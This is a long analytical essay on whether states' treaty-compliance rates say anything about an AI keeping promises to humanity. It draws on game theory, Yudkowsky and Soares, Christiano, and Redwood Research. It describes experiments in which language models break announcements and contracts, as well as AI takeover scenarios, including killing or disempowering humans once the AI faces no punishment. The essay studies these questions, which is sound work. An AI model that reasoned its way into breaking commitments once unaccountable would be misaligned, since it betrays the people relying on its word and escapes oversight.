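Average compliance can fall smoothly even if every individual relationship collapses suddenly, so assuming a steady decline is not necessarily cautious. If 100 weak states each lost their hold over a stronger partner at a different power ratio, and each partner kept its promises until that point and broke them afterwards, the overall compliance rate would fall gradually. Humanity would face one AI with one such breaking point, which could not be located even from a perfect record of the average.

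## Who is bound by the promise

A state or an AI can change between making a promise and having to keep it. A president may sign a treaty whose obligations fall due under a successor from a rival party, and a developer may retrain an AI several times in the meantime. Game theory usually leaves out these changes and treats the state or AI as one player that both makes the promise and decides whether to keep it.

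### Governments change, but they also face opponents

A treaty legally binds a state no matter who governs it, but new leaders do not always accept this. In 2018, Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran that Barack Obama's government had helped negotiate three years earlier. A change of regime can do more damage to a state's commitments. The Bolsheviks repudiated the tsar's foreign debts in 1918, which fits Leeds's finding that states broke alliances more often after the way they made policy had changed.

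Having many people involved can also protect a treaty. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles. In 1985, Ronald Reagan's administration announced a looser reading of the treaty, which would have allowed it to test defences in space. Senator Sam Nunn and others objected that the Senate had approved the treaty on a stricter reading, and Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond it. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew under George W. Bush after giving the required six months' notice.

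A state's compliance rate therefore depends on what its leaders want and on what their opponents let them do. Suppose, using invented figures, that leaders want to break 40% of their treaties, and courts, legislatures or officials stop them half the time. The state would keep 80%, while an AI with the same inclinations and no internal opponents would keep 60%. But if half of the cases where leaders wanted to break a treaty arose only because a new leader had taken over, an AI that never changed its mind would want to break only 20% of its agreements and would also keep 80%. Without real figures, it is unclear whether internal politics makes states more or less reliable than a unified AI would be.

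### Which AI has to perform

The simplest case is a single AI that runs continuously and has goals that never change, because the same AI that signs an agreement then has to carry it out. Current chatbots, by contrast, run only when a user writes to them, so a chatbot cannot keep a promise to remind someone tomorrow unless its developer has given it a scheduler.

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 293 requests of this kind, such as a reminder to pay the rent. With no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open-weight models promised something they could not do, or reported doing something they had not done, in 45.9% of replies. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%. Telling the small models that they could not act after the conversation cut their failures nearly in half. The models never got a chance to keep their empty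 promises, so these were not betrayals.

A developer can also run thousands of copies of one model at the same time, and a promise by one copy may require all the others to carry it out. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes a case in which humans tell one copy that another accepted a deal on behalf of every copy, and ask it to do its part because it has the same goals. But this copy does not remember agreeing, and it has good reason to suspect a test, because researchers routinely put AIs in invented situations. Redwood Research suggests that AI companies never deceive their models about deals, and that they reserve a particular string of text for honest messages and stop outsiders from using it. These measures would help a copy find out what it is bound to do, but they would not give it a reason to do it.

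Copies of an AI also differ from allied states because they share the same parameters. If one ally breaks its promise to fight, the others may still fight, since each has its own government. But whatever leads one copy to break a promise will probably lead many others to break it too, unless it was something only that copy had seen. Reputation may also restrain copies less than it restrains states. A government that defaults on a loan still has to deal with its creditors afterward. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that people can start and end AI agents at will, so these agents may lack the stable reputation that sustains long-term cooperation.

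Successors are the hardest case, and the bargain with the growing AI always involves one, because the AI must become far more capable before it has to keep its promise. It may do this by redesigning itself or training a replacement. If it promised only to get free, it has no reason to pass the promise on. If it cares about keeping its word, it has a strong reason to make its successor care too, though it may not know how. If the developer retrains the AI, the AI may have no say, and training meant to make it better at its job could accidentally remove its commitment to keeping its word.

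When a new president takes office, officials, courts and allies still expect the country to honour its treaties. A successor AI could have a complete record of its predecessor's promise without facing any such pressure to keep it.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect betrayal

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the growing AI would break its word. Apart from the claim that it would be playing its last round with humanity, their argument has three premises:

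- human honour is an accident of evolution that an AI is unlikely to share;
- a promise binds at most the AI that makes it;
- humans cannot verify what that AI will become.

People sometimes keep promises to someone who can no longer help or harm them. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this by the limits of natural selection. The benefits of a good reputation lie far in the future, and genes that made people keep promises only when their reputation was at stake would have been hard to evolve. A general distaste for cheating was easier to evolve. An AI could keep deals when its reputation matters without having that distaste, just as it could investigate surprising things because doing so is useful, without enjoying it. Even among humans, honour varies by culture and often does not extend to strangers.

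One could reply that training might take the same shortcut for the same reason. "Keep your promises" is a simpler rule than "keep your promises unless you can safely break them", and an AI that rarely met a safe chance to cheat in training might learn the simpler one. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI's parameters during training, would find exactly the shortcut humans use. They expect that even a preference for keeping deals that developers deliberately trained in would turn into something strange, about as close to real promise-keeping as eating ice cream is to having children. But any disposition that led an AI to hand over humanity's share would be enough, even if it differed from human honour. The evolutionary story does not settle whether training can produce a lasting disposition of this kind, which is an empirical question.

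Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weak AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. They think of this honourable manner as a mask that largely controls what a weak AI does but would fail in a superintelligence. They would treat the weak AI and the superintelligence as different people, and they note that most adults do not feel obliged to keep promises they made at age four. They warn against taking this comparison too far. It does fail in one respect, because a four-year-old has little say in what kind of adult it becomes, whereas an AI that redesigns itself may have a great deal.

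Their point about verification applies even to a sincere AI. They imagine a company negotiating with its AI while a reckless competitor is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy them both. The company and the AI would both gain from an honest deal, and the AI might be able to commit itself, but the company could not tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake, since a young AI may be wrong about what it will decide once it is far more intelligent.

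### A used car for $8,000

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. If q is the chance that the car works, buying it pays on average only if

10,000q > 8,000

so q must be above 80%. At 74.5%, the rate at which Leeds and colleagues found that states honoured their alliances, the buyer would lose an average of $550 per car.

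Humans who accept the growing AI's bargain give up whatever they could expect if they refused. Suppose a broken promise would leave them with nothing. If refusing would be worth 90% as much to them as a kept promise, they should accept only if the AI is more than 90% likely to keep its promise. If they expected a competitor's AI to destroy them anyway, a 10% chance might be enough. Worse alternatives lower the probability they need without making the AI any more honest, and Yudkowsky and Soares warn people not to talk themselves into a deal because they have no other option.

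The share of working cars also depends on the buyer. In the example, most of the salesmen are smarter than the buyer, and they bring out the broken cars when they notice that a buyer cannot tell good cars from bad. If 95% of the cars offered to a mechanic work, a neighbour who knows nothing about cars cannot expect the same rate. Treaty records have a similar problem as a guide to AI, because they mostly come from parties that could check on each other to some extent.

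A fair inspection would help the buyer. If half the cars work, and a test passes 95% of the working cars and 10% of the broken ones, about 90% of the cars that pass will work. But if the salesman supplies the test and has rigged it to pass broken cars as often as working ones, a car that passes still has only a 50% chance of working. Yudkowsky and Soares have the same worry about any lie detector or safeguard that a clever AI helps to design.

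### Programs that can read each other

Two parties that can read each other's minds may not need to rely on promises. In 2014, researchers at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute studied programs that play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. One of these, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cheats otherwise.

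Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let C be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. If a proof of C exists, each FairBot can find it and learn that the other will cooperate. Both then cooperate, which makes C true.
2. The reasoning in step 1 can itself be written as a formal proof that if C is provable, then C is true.
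3. Löb's theorem says that whenever a formal system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement. So a proof of C exists, and both FairBots find it and cooperate.

This works even if the two programs are written in different programming languages. A program that always cheats cannot exploit FairBot, because there is no proof that the program will cooperate. Another design, PrudentBot, cooperates with programs like FairBot but cheats against some programs that it can exploit.

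Humans who would release an AI whether or not it was going to keep its promise would be suckers in this sense. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the AI would have a reason to keep its promise only if humans really would have refused to release an AI that was going to break it. Humans cannot yet tell which AIs would keep their promises. FairBot can analyse the logic of the program it reads, but a modern AI consists of billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. Humans would also have to predict the decisions of a superintelligence that does not exist yet. Some people hope to prove that an AI is safe, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no known theorem would both imply a good outcome for people and be provable for an AI acting in an unknown environment.

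States cannot observe each other's intentions directly either, but they still make treaties. They rely on weaker evidence, such as inspections of missile sites, and on being able to respond if that evidence suggests a violation. Humans might gather similar evidence about a superintelligence, but they could do little in response if it suggested a violation.

### What could make an AI more reliable than a government

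A newly elected government can abandon agreements that its rivals made. An AI with stable goals would not undergo this kind of change, but its stability helps only if those goals favour keeping the promise, since it could be just as consistent in intending to cheat.

Humans can also study an AI more closely than they can study a foreign government. They have its parameters, and researchers may learn to read these well enough to detect a plan to cheat. They can also put thousands of copies in situations where cheating would benefit them and count how many cheat, whereas nobody could rerun the Cuban missile crisis to see how the Soviet Union would act. But such tests also make it harder to strike a real deal because, as Redwood Research notes, an AI that expects endless made-up situations may doubt a genuine offer. An AI that suspected a test could also behave well until it was sure that the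 situation was real. Even if humans understood the current AI well, they would still have to work out what its successor would do.

Developers might also train AIs to keep agreements. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes AI agents that obey the state that deploys them except when an order would violate a designated treaty. If two countries had agreed not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, such an agent would refuse to take part in one of these attacks. AI companies already train models to follow written principles, and Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on data that include the norms of international humanitarian law. The article presents treaty-following agents as a way for states to make believable commitments, if the remaining technical, legal and political problems can be solved.

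If the proposal worked, states would probably comply more often, because a leader who wanted to break a treaty would need agents willing to help. Judges and legislators can already hold a government to its commitments, and the agents would be a further check. The agents would offer less reassurance about the growing AI, which would be keeping its own promise with nobody able to correct it. A treaty-following agent carries out a state's promise, and the state can still correct the agent if it misbehaves.

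The AI's training would therefore have to survive the change into a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would. Developers who could guarantee that might be able to train the AI to care about people directly, making a bargain unnecessary. But keeping one's word may be easier to teach than the full range of human values. If so, a bargain could work with an AI that developers had otherwise failed to align.

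### Experiments with language models

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups measured how often language models do what they say they will do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on single decisions in six games. In one game, diners split a bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish and let the others pay for most of it. The researchers told a model what it and the other players had announced, then asked for its actual choice. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates for individual models ranging from 29.4% to 68.2%.

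This is weak evidence of dishonesty. The researchers assigned the announcements and told the models to maximise the payout. The scenarios also covered every combination of announcements, including some in which a group of fishermen would have destroyed their own fishery by keeping their word. The models broke their announcements in 72.9% of the cases where they could gain by it without hurting the group, but in only 38.4% of the cases where they would gain at the group's expense.

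A companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let groups of five models make their own announcements over ten rounds. How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game, ranging from 0% to 61.9% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, 15.3% to 96.7% for GPT-5.2, and 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama-4-Maverick.

How often the models broke their word did not always show whether they were cooperating. In the restaurant game, groups of Llama models announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off. When Claude and GPT models played together, they began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one about nine times in ten. By the fourth round, they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. They now kept their word perfectly because they had stopped promising anything useful, much as states can achieve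 high compliance with treaties that require little of them.

The board game Diplomacy is closer to alliance politics, because players negotiate freely and nothing enforces their agreements. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tracked the promises of four models that played France in eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two in between. The models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral and 19% to 49% of their non-aggression promises. This is mildly encouraging, because the growing AI's promise is also partly one of restraint. But the AI judges compared each promise only with the next set of orders, and it is fairly easy to leave a neighbour alone for one turn.

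*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment most like the growing AI's bargain. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol played either a caterer or a customer over eleven simulated weeks. The researchers supplied the contracts, and the other party was a program that complied as long as the model did. The models broke between 16% and 90% of the contracts, depending on the model and its role, and making the contracts easier to fulfil did not reduce the breaches.

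GPT-5.6-Sol had the worst record as a customer. It complied on 83% of its turns but broke 90% of its contracts, usually by withholding the last payment after the caterer had delivered everything. A superintelligence that had already received everything humans could give it would have a similar opportunity to break its agreements.

The main instructions in this experiment told the models to maximise their own utility. When Sajja and colleagues told them not to be the first to break the contract, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the models broke only 2.8% to 13.1% of contracts. Current models' behaviour therefore depends heavily on what their instructions say about promises. This is encouraging for anyone training AIs to keep agreements, but a superintelligence that had outgrown human control would not have to follow human instructions.

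These results give some evidence about whether trained machines keep promises, but the rates range from 0% to 98.6%, so a forecaster must still decide which game is the right comparison. Shi and colleagues warn against using the rates from their repeated games as estimates for deployed systems outside the conditions they tested. A superintelligence would be much further from those conditions. The models played short games for points, and none could gain lasting power by breaking its word.

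The experiments also didn't test a change of party, because the model that had to keep each promise was the same one that had made it or received it from the researchers. Researchers could study this now by having one model make a promise and then asking its successor to keep it, even when doing so puts the successor at a disadvantage. A high rate of kept promises would still be only suggestive, because the developer would have trained the successor, whereas the growing AI might design its own.

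## Whether the rates set an upper or a lower bound

Calling the states' compliance rate an upper bound is a stronger claim than giving the AI a low chance of keeping its promise. States keep about two-thirds of their promises. Someone could give the growing AI a 40% chance of keeping its own and still admit that some AIs might be far more reliable than states, which an upper bound of two-thirds rules out.

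### The argument for an upper bound

Yudkowsky and Soares supply most of the reasons for an upper bound in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, although they never compare the AI with a measured compliance rate. To get a bound from their reasons, one would have to add some premises about states:

- parties keep fewer promises as they gain less from future dealings, face weaker punishment and outgrow everyone who might punish them;
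- the AI would be worse placed than any state in all of these respects;
- nothing else about the AI would make it more reliable than a state;
- the states' rate comes from promises comparable to the AI's.

If all four are true, the AI is at most as likely as states to keep its word.

The alliance data support the claim that compliance falls with power. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds found that major powers broke their commitments more often than other states did, even though they could presumably keep them more easily. Power does make many promises easier to keep. A rich country can easily pay a promised million dollars, while a poor one may have to close a hospital to do it. This ease is a stronger reason to expect compliance from an AI than from a major power, because fighting a war is a heavy burden even for a major power, while an AI might be able to keep its promise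 using almost none of its resources.

Whether the AI would have less reason than any state to keep its agreements depends on whether it has rivals. An AI with several equals might need partners and fear punishment, much as a state does. In Thompson's model, for example, an AI takes less from humans who can move to a rival. A defender of the upper bound can limit the claim to an AI without rivals, which is the kind Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

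Alliances are also a poor comparison for the AI's promise, which could be harder or easier to keep. Britain and other powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839. Britain honoured the guarantee in 1914, partly for strategic reasons of its own, and lost more than 700,000 soldiers in the war that followed. If the AI has promised something harder than that, states would keep such promises less often than the alliance rates suggest, and those rates would still be an upper bound, though a loose one. If it has promised something much easier, states might keep such promises 95% of the time, and the AI could do worse than states while still keeping its promises more than two-thirds of the time.

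The remaining premise is that nothing else makes an AI more likely than a state to keep its agreements. This covers every feature an AI might have, including ones nobody has thought of. Obvious possible counterexamples include goals that do not change at elections and training in keeping promises.

### What one advantage does to a bound

Suppose, using invented figures, that states keep two-thirds of their promises, which is odds of 2 to 1. For an AI, having no use for future dealings halves those odds, having nobody to fear halves them again, and overwhelming power halves them a third time. The AI's odds are then 1 to 4, or a 20% chance. If its training multiplies those odds by ten, they become 2.5 to 1, or 71%. That is higher than the states' 67%, so the states' rate is not an upper bound, even though three of the four features count against the AI. Any advantage that multiplied the odds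 by more than eight would have the same effect.

If the training only quadrupled the odds, the AI would have a 50% chance, so someone who doubts that any advantage could multiply the odds by eight can still expect the AI to do worse than states. That expectation is only a tendency, and supporting it requires judging how large the features' effects are, not just counting the features on each side.

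Multiplying the features together may also be wrong, because the size of each disadvantage may depend on whether the AI has the advantage. An AI that valued keeping its word as an end in itself would do so whether or not anyone could punish it, so the three disadvantages would not affect its compliance. They might rule out compliance by an AI with no such motive.

### The argument for a lower bound

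An argument for a lower bound reverses the one above, and it too has to be put together from parts:

- states often break promises because their governments or aims have changed, and the AI's goals would be stable;
- keeping its promise would cost the AI much less, relative to its wealth, than war costs a state;
- developers can train an AI to keep its word;
- the states' rate comes from wars, when promises are hardest to keep;
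- nothing else about the AI would make it less reliable than a state.

Almost everyone in this debate would reject the last premise, because a supreme AI would have no one to punish it. Without that premise, the argument for a strict lower bound fails. An optimist can reply that punishment matters only to a party that would otherwise cheat, but then the argument depends almost entirely on whether training can produce an AI that would keep its agreements without the threat of punishment.

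Stable goals would remove only some of the causes of broken alliances. Leeds linked violations to changes in policymaking, which an AI with stable goals might avoid, and to shifts in power, which the bargain requires. An AI could also consistently intend to cheat, so stability pushes its true chance of complying towards 0 or 100%. Stability raises the average across such AIs only if more of them are sincere than not.

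Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if a trained preference for keeping deals survived into superintelligence, keeping people happy and free would almost surely not be the best way to satisfy it. An AI that wanted as many kept promises as possible could make trillions of trivial promises to copies of itself and keep them all, and breaking its promise to humanity would barely reduce the total. Humans need the AI to keep only one promise, but an AI whose preference came out slightly wrong could break that one as easily as any other.

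The strain of war makes the alliance rate look low, and Leeds's 75% is impressive when keeping the promise could mean losing an army. But war tests whether a party will honor a promise that has become hard to keep. A person may pass that test by repaying a loan in a bad year, with the bank watching, and still keep a wallet found on an empty street. The AI's situation would be more like finding the wallet, because it could break its promise without risk.

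### Averages and single cases

Both arguments also need a rate that applies to the party in question, and the published rates are averages. The two-thirds in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* could come from states that all keep their promises about that often. It could also come from 60 reliable states that keep 95% of their promises and 30 unreliable ones that keep 10%, if each state made the same number:

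(60 × 95% + 30 × 10%) / 90 ≈ 67%

In the mixed group, no state has a compliance rate anywhere near 67%.

Suppose an AI would be somewhat less reliable than a state in the same position. If states in that position are reliable, the AI might keep 90% of its promises, well above the supposed upper bound of 67%. If they are unreliable, the AI would keep less than 10%, and the upper bound would be correct but far too high. A lower bound of 67% has the same problem, since an AI twice as reliable as the worst states would keep only 20% of its promises.

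The average can also change without any state changing its behaviour. If there were 45 states of each kind, the average would be about 53%. A real bound on the chance that an AI would keep its agreements could hardly depend on how many times the Arab League's treaty came up.

The only way around this is to compare the AI with every state. If an AI would be less reliable than the least reliable state, that state's compliance rate is an upper bound on the AI's, and the average is irrelevant. Few people would make that comparison from alliance data alone, because the worst records cover only a handful of wars.

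### Whether a tiny share is too cheap to refuse

The premise about how much the AI would give up by keeping an agreement has led to a long dispute among people who study AI risk over whether a superintelligence that had taken over would leave humans alive. That is a smaller favour than most of the proposed bargains involve, but the same reasoning applies to any promise the AI could keep by giving up very little.

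Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would give up very little by sparing humans. He guesses that killing them would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, mostly by letting it expand faster. An AI that expanded as fast as possible would destroy the human habitat as a by-product, and keeping the Earth livable might delay it by something like a month. Distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach as the universe expands, so a delay would lose some of them. If the number of reachable galaxies fell evenly to zero over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose less than one part in a hundred billion.

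Christiano argues that even a tiny preference for humans' survival would be enough for an AI to spare them, since doing so would use so little of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they don't believe in. He thinks preferences form in messy ways, so an AI would quite plausibly care a little about the civilization that made it.

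Soares's essay argues that a completely indifferent AI would take the Earth's energy as well as the Sun's, even though the Sun has far more. It would harvest the Earth's living matter as long as this yielded more energy than it takes to collect. Soares recalls from an old calculation that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on it in a day. Even if the AI left the biosphere alone, people would freeze once it had enclosed the Sun to capture its output. Humans' small share of the available energy would not protect them, because an indifferent AI has no reason to give up even a small gain.

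Soares adds that humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, so killing them may be easier than guarding against them. A commenter answers that several superintelligent guards for every human would still use far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. That answer seems good enough if the AI cares slightly about people, but an AI that didn't care would gain nothing from using resources on guards.

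Both sides accept the same rule. Let k be the largest share of its resources that the AI would give up to keep its promise, and c the share that keeping it requires. The AI keeps its promise if

k > c

Christiano argues that c may be a billionth or less, so even a minute k would be enough. Soares argues that if k is zero, no positive c is small enough. These points are compatible, and each man largely accepts the other's, but they disagree about how likely k is to be zero. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts when it becomes highly intelligent, is almost as hard as fully aligning it. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but he expects such an AI to replace humans with an improved imitation.

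Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if misaligned AIs seize power, there is about an 85% chance that they have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, either from their own preferences or because somebody else would give them something in return. The post adds that a small motivation might not be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, or be in a race with other AIs. It might also never get round to it, just as human organisations almost never do a good job of very minor priorities that need very few resources and are unrelated to their main work. Allowing for these possibilities, the post estimates a chance of around 70% that a small motivation exists and is enough. One reader who replied to the post put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%.

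These are estimates of mercy by AIs that have already taken over, and a promise may ask for far more than mercy:

| What the AI would provide | Share of its resources |
|---|---|
| Humans kept alive only as digital copies of their minds | Perhaps a trillionth (Redwood Research) |
| Humans kept alive in their bodies | Well under a billionth (Redwood Research) |
| The Earth preserved | Probably under a billionth (Redwood Research) |
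| The split that Kaarel proposes | About half |

Redwood Research gives perhaps a 30% chance that an AI would be willing to devote more than a thousandth of all resources to human survival, which it counts as a large motivation. Half the universe is 500 times that threshold, so the argument that human survival would take only a small share of resources offers almost no support for Kaarel's bargain or for the "significant fraction" that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss.

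Humans could respond by asking for less. If the AI could eventually settle ten billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would still be ten galaxies, so a modest request gives up very little that humans could use soon. It also makes an AI with a weak motive to keep its promise much more likely to do so, though it doesn't help if the AI has no such motive. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* claims that a superintelligence would not give up resources "even in small quantities" to keep its word, which makes sense if k is zero but is much too strong if k is small.

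*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes a position in between. It expects humanity to survive on relatively meagre resources, possibly because AIs will value human welfare at least slightly, which could be enough once supporting humans takes only raw matter and computing power. It places the remaining danger of extinction in the transition before that. On this view, humans should prefer a promise that falls due late, when AIs can keep it with little sacrifice, provided humans survive until then.

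### Several rival AIs that still trade with humans

If several AIs of similar strength share the world, and humans still make some things the AIs want, each AI has future dealings to protect and rivals that can punish it. States are in much the same position, so the main reason for treating their compliance rates as an upper bound no longer applies. An AI with steady goals and some training in honesty could well keep more of its promises than a typical government does.

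The rates don't set a lower bound either, because competition can make an AI lose much more by keeping a promise. Suppose ten AIs are racing to claim the same galaxies. Together they would lose almost nothing if they all waited three days to spare the Earth, but an AI that waited alone might lose most of its tenth to the others. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover, since a few days can greatly change one AI's share even when they don't change the total. Soares doubts that long struggles over resources will happen, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

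The AIs could agree to wait together, but as rivals they would face the usual temptations to break that agreement too. In this case, the state rates set neither an upper nor a lower bound on the AI's compliance, though they do at least describe parties in a similar position.

### One unchallenged AI that is indifferent to humans

If the AI has no rivals and doesn't care about people or promises, k is zero and it breaks any promise it would lose something by keeping. The treaty rates then hold as an upper bound by a wide margin, but not as a lower bound, whether it promised a large share of the universe or a tiny one.

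Such an AI might still spare humans for its own purposes, as the patient ruler in Thompson's model does. But that ruler taxes people instead of buying from them, so if it had promised to respect their property, it would break that promise every year, however well they lived. It could comply if it had promised only what it was going to leave them anyway, but then humans would have gained nothing from the agreement.

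One serious objection to the upper bound in this case is that the AI may not be certain that nobody can reward or punish it. Christiano suggests that humans who survived elsewhere might simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and offer resources to those that behave kindly. Redwood Research adds that the AI might one day meet aliens willing to pay for living humans. An AI indifferent to humans could then have a selfish reason to spare them. Soares accepts that aliens might buy stored copies of human minds, but finds most such arguments relatively implausible.

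These prospects could matter only for a promise that takes few resources to keep. Suppose the AI sees one chance in a million of a reward. If keeping a promise takes a billionth of its resources, the promise is worth keeping when the reward would exceed a thousandth of them. If it takes half, the reward would have to exceed 500,000 times everything the AI owns. The upper bound is therefore secure for large promises but open to some doubt for very small ones. Even for those, the buyers would be paying for live humans, and the AI could deliver them while breaking every other term of the agreement.

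### One unchallenged AI that values keeping its word

Now suppose that the AI is just as powerful but cares about keeping its promises as an end in itself. It would have little temptation to break them, even though nobody can punish it and it needs nothing from humans. State compliance rates would then not set an upper bound, because this AI could keep its word far more reliably than any state.

The lower bound holds only if the AI cares enough about keeping its word and understands the promise as humans did. An AI that would give up at most a tenth of its resources to do so will keep a promise to give a hundredth but break a promise to give half, much as many people would return a lost wallet but not a lost fortune. So k, the most it would give up, must exceed the promised share. An AI with a slightly different idea of what it had promised might give the full share to the improved imitations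 that Soares expects, and believe it had kept its promise.

If the AI cares enough and understands the promise correctly, its chance of performing is close to 100%, well above the rates for states, so those rates still hold as a lower bound. Humans could improve their odds by asking for a small share and describing it carefully. They would still need to know that they were dealing with this kind of AI, which they cannot yet verify.

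### A forecast across the three cases

A forecaster who does not know which kind of AI to expect has to average over the possibilities. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the rival AIs would keep a given promise 65% of the time, the indifferent AI 1% and the AI that values its word 95%. If the forecaster gives these cases probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, the average is 39%, well below the two-thirds for alliances. With probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%, it is 67%, about the same as for alliances. A still more hopeful forecaster would get an average above the alliance rate.

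Yudkowsky and Soares would consider an indifferent AI most likely, so they should expect an AI to do much worse than states. Christiano's guess about messy preferences supports a higher estimate, at least for small promises. Either view can justify adjusting the estimate in one direction, but neither justifies treating the state rates as a bound unless its holder gives the opposite kind of AI no chance.

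## Whether the rates are informative at all

Even if states' compliance rate sets no bound on the AI's, it might still be a sensible starting point for estimating it. People who deny this may say that the rates supply "no informative prior". This could mean that the rate should not change anyone's estimate for the AI at all, that it should change the estimate only slightly, or that no single probability that the AI will keep its promise is defensible.

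A simple formula helps to separate these claims. Let w be the probability that the AI resembles states closely enough to share their compliance rate, c. Let u be the chance that it keeps its promise if it does not resemble them. The estimate is then

wc + (1 − w)u

If states turned out to keep 90% of their promises instead of 50%, and u stayed the same, the estimate would rise by 40 percentage points times w. That is 8 points if w is 0.2 and 0.4 points if w is 0.01. The rate would make no difference only if w were exactly zero, which is hard to defend because nobody can rule out that an AI trained on human writing would treat promises roughly as governments do. The claim that the rate has a slight effect only requires w to be small. Someone who thinks that no probability is defensible is objecting mainly to u, for which nobody has any data.

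### Forecasting without a reference class

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, deriving it from a trusted theory, or asking people to trust the forecaster's judgment, but they think all three methods fail for extinction from AI.

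Narayanan and Kapoor place predictions on a spectrum according to how useful past events are for making them. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to future ones. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data chosen, which is good enough for insurance. Political events are harder to classify. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Extinction from AI is so much further along the spectrum that Narayanan and Kapoor say it has no reference class, though they call this "a matter of degree, not kind". They dismiss animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, the sort of classes that Freitas-Groff averaged, because these are no evidence of whether anyone will build a superintelligence or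 lose control of it.

Physicists have a theory that lets them calculate how often large asteroids should hit the Earth from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Forecasts based on judgment differ widely. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament had months to persuade each other, and the AI experts still ended with a median estimate of 3% for extinction by 2100, against 0.38% for people with strong forecasting records. A strong record doesn't establish who is right about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never goes below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, telling them apart with confidence would take something like a hundred million forecasts.

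None of this is about promises, and only some of it applies to them. The objection about reference classes applies almost unchanged, since we can learn no more about what training does to an AI from treaties than from animal extinctions. The objection about track records depends on the event being very rare, and kept promises may not be rare. If superintelligent AIs kept 70% of their promises, a few dozen results would be enough to show that a forecast of 40% was too low, but there are no results yet.

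Narayanan and Kapoor also insist that a government must be able to justify the numbers behind a policy that restricts people's freedom. They use this requirement to argue against restrictions on AI development, but it can also be applied to people who want to give an AI power over everyone because it would probably keep its word. They should be able to justify that probability to everyone else.

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, but vaguer ones, as when they call a risk "negligible". A number also lets others see when a forecaster changes their mind and by how much. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the combined estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus that it would do so rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident predictions that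 it would invade and that it would not.

That is a good argument for stating a probability, but no reason to take it from treaties. The Ukraine forecasters also had fresh, relevant news every day. Humans dealing with the growing AI would have plenty of news about it too, but they might not agree on what any of it meant.

### Evidence that fits rival theories

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific approaches would give roughly the same figure from the evidence. The chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact is canonical, because everyone accepts the same theory of orbits and each new observation brings their estimates closer. The essay argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, because present evidence fits the rival theories about equally well. Econometricians call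 this partial identification, which means that even unlimited data of the available kind would narrow the answer only to a range.

The reasoning follows from Bayes' rule, and it transfers easily to promises. Suppose one theory holds that training can give an AI a lasting respect for its word, so a supreme AI would keep its promise 90% of the time. Another holds that AIs keep promises only while they need people, so the figure is 10%. Both predict that weak AIs will mostly behave well. Someone who gives the first theory a 90% chance of being right estimates

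0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%

and someone who gives it a 10% chance gets 18%. If weak AIs then keep a thousand promises, as both theories predicted, the likelihood ratio is 1 and neither person has any reason to move.

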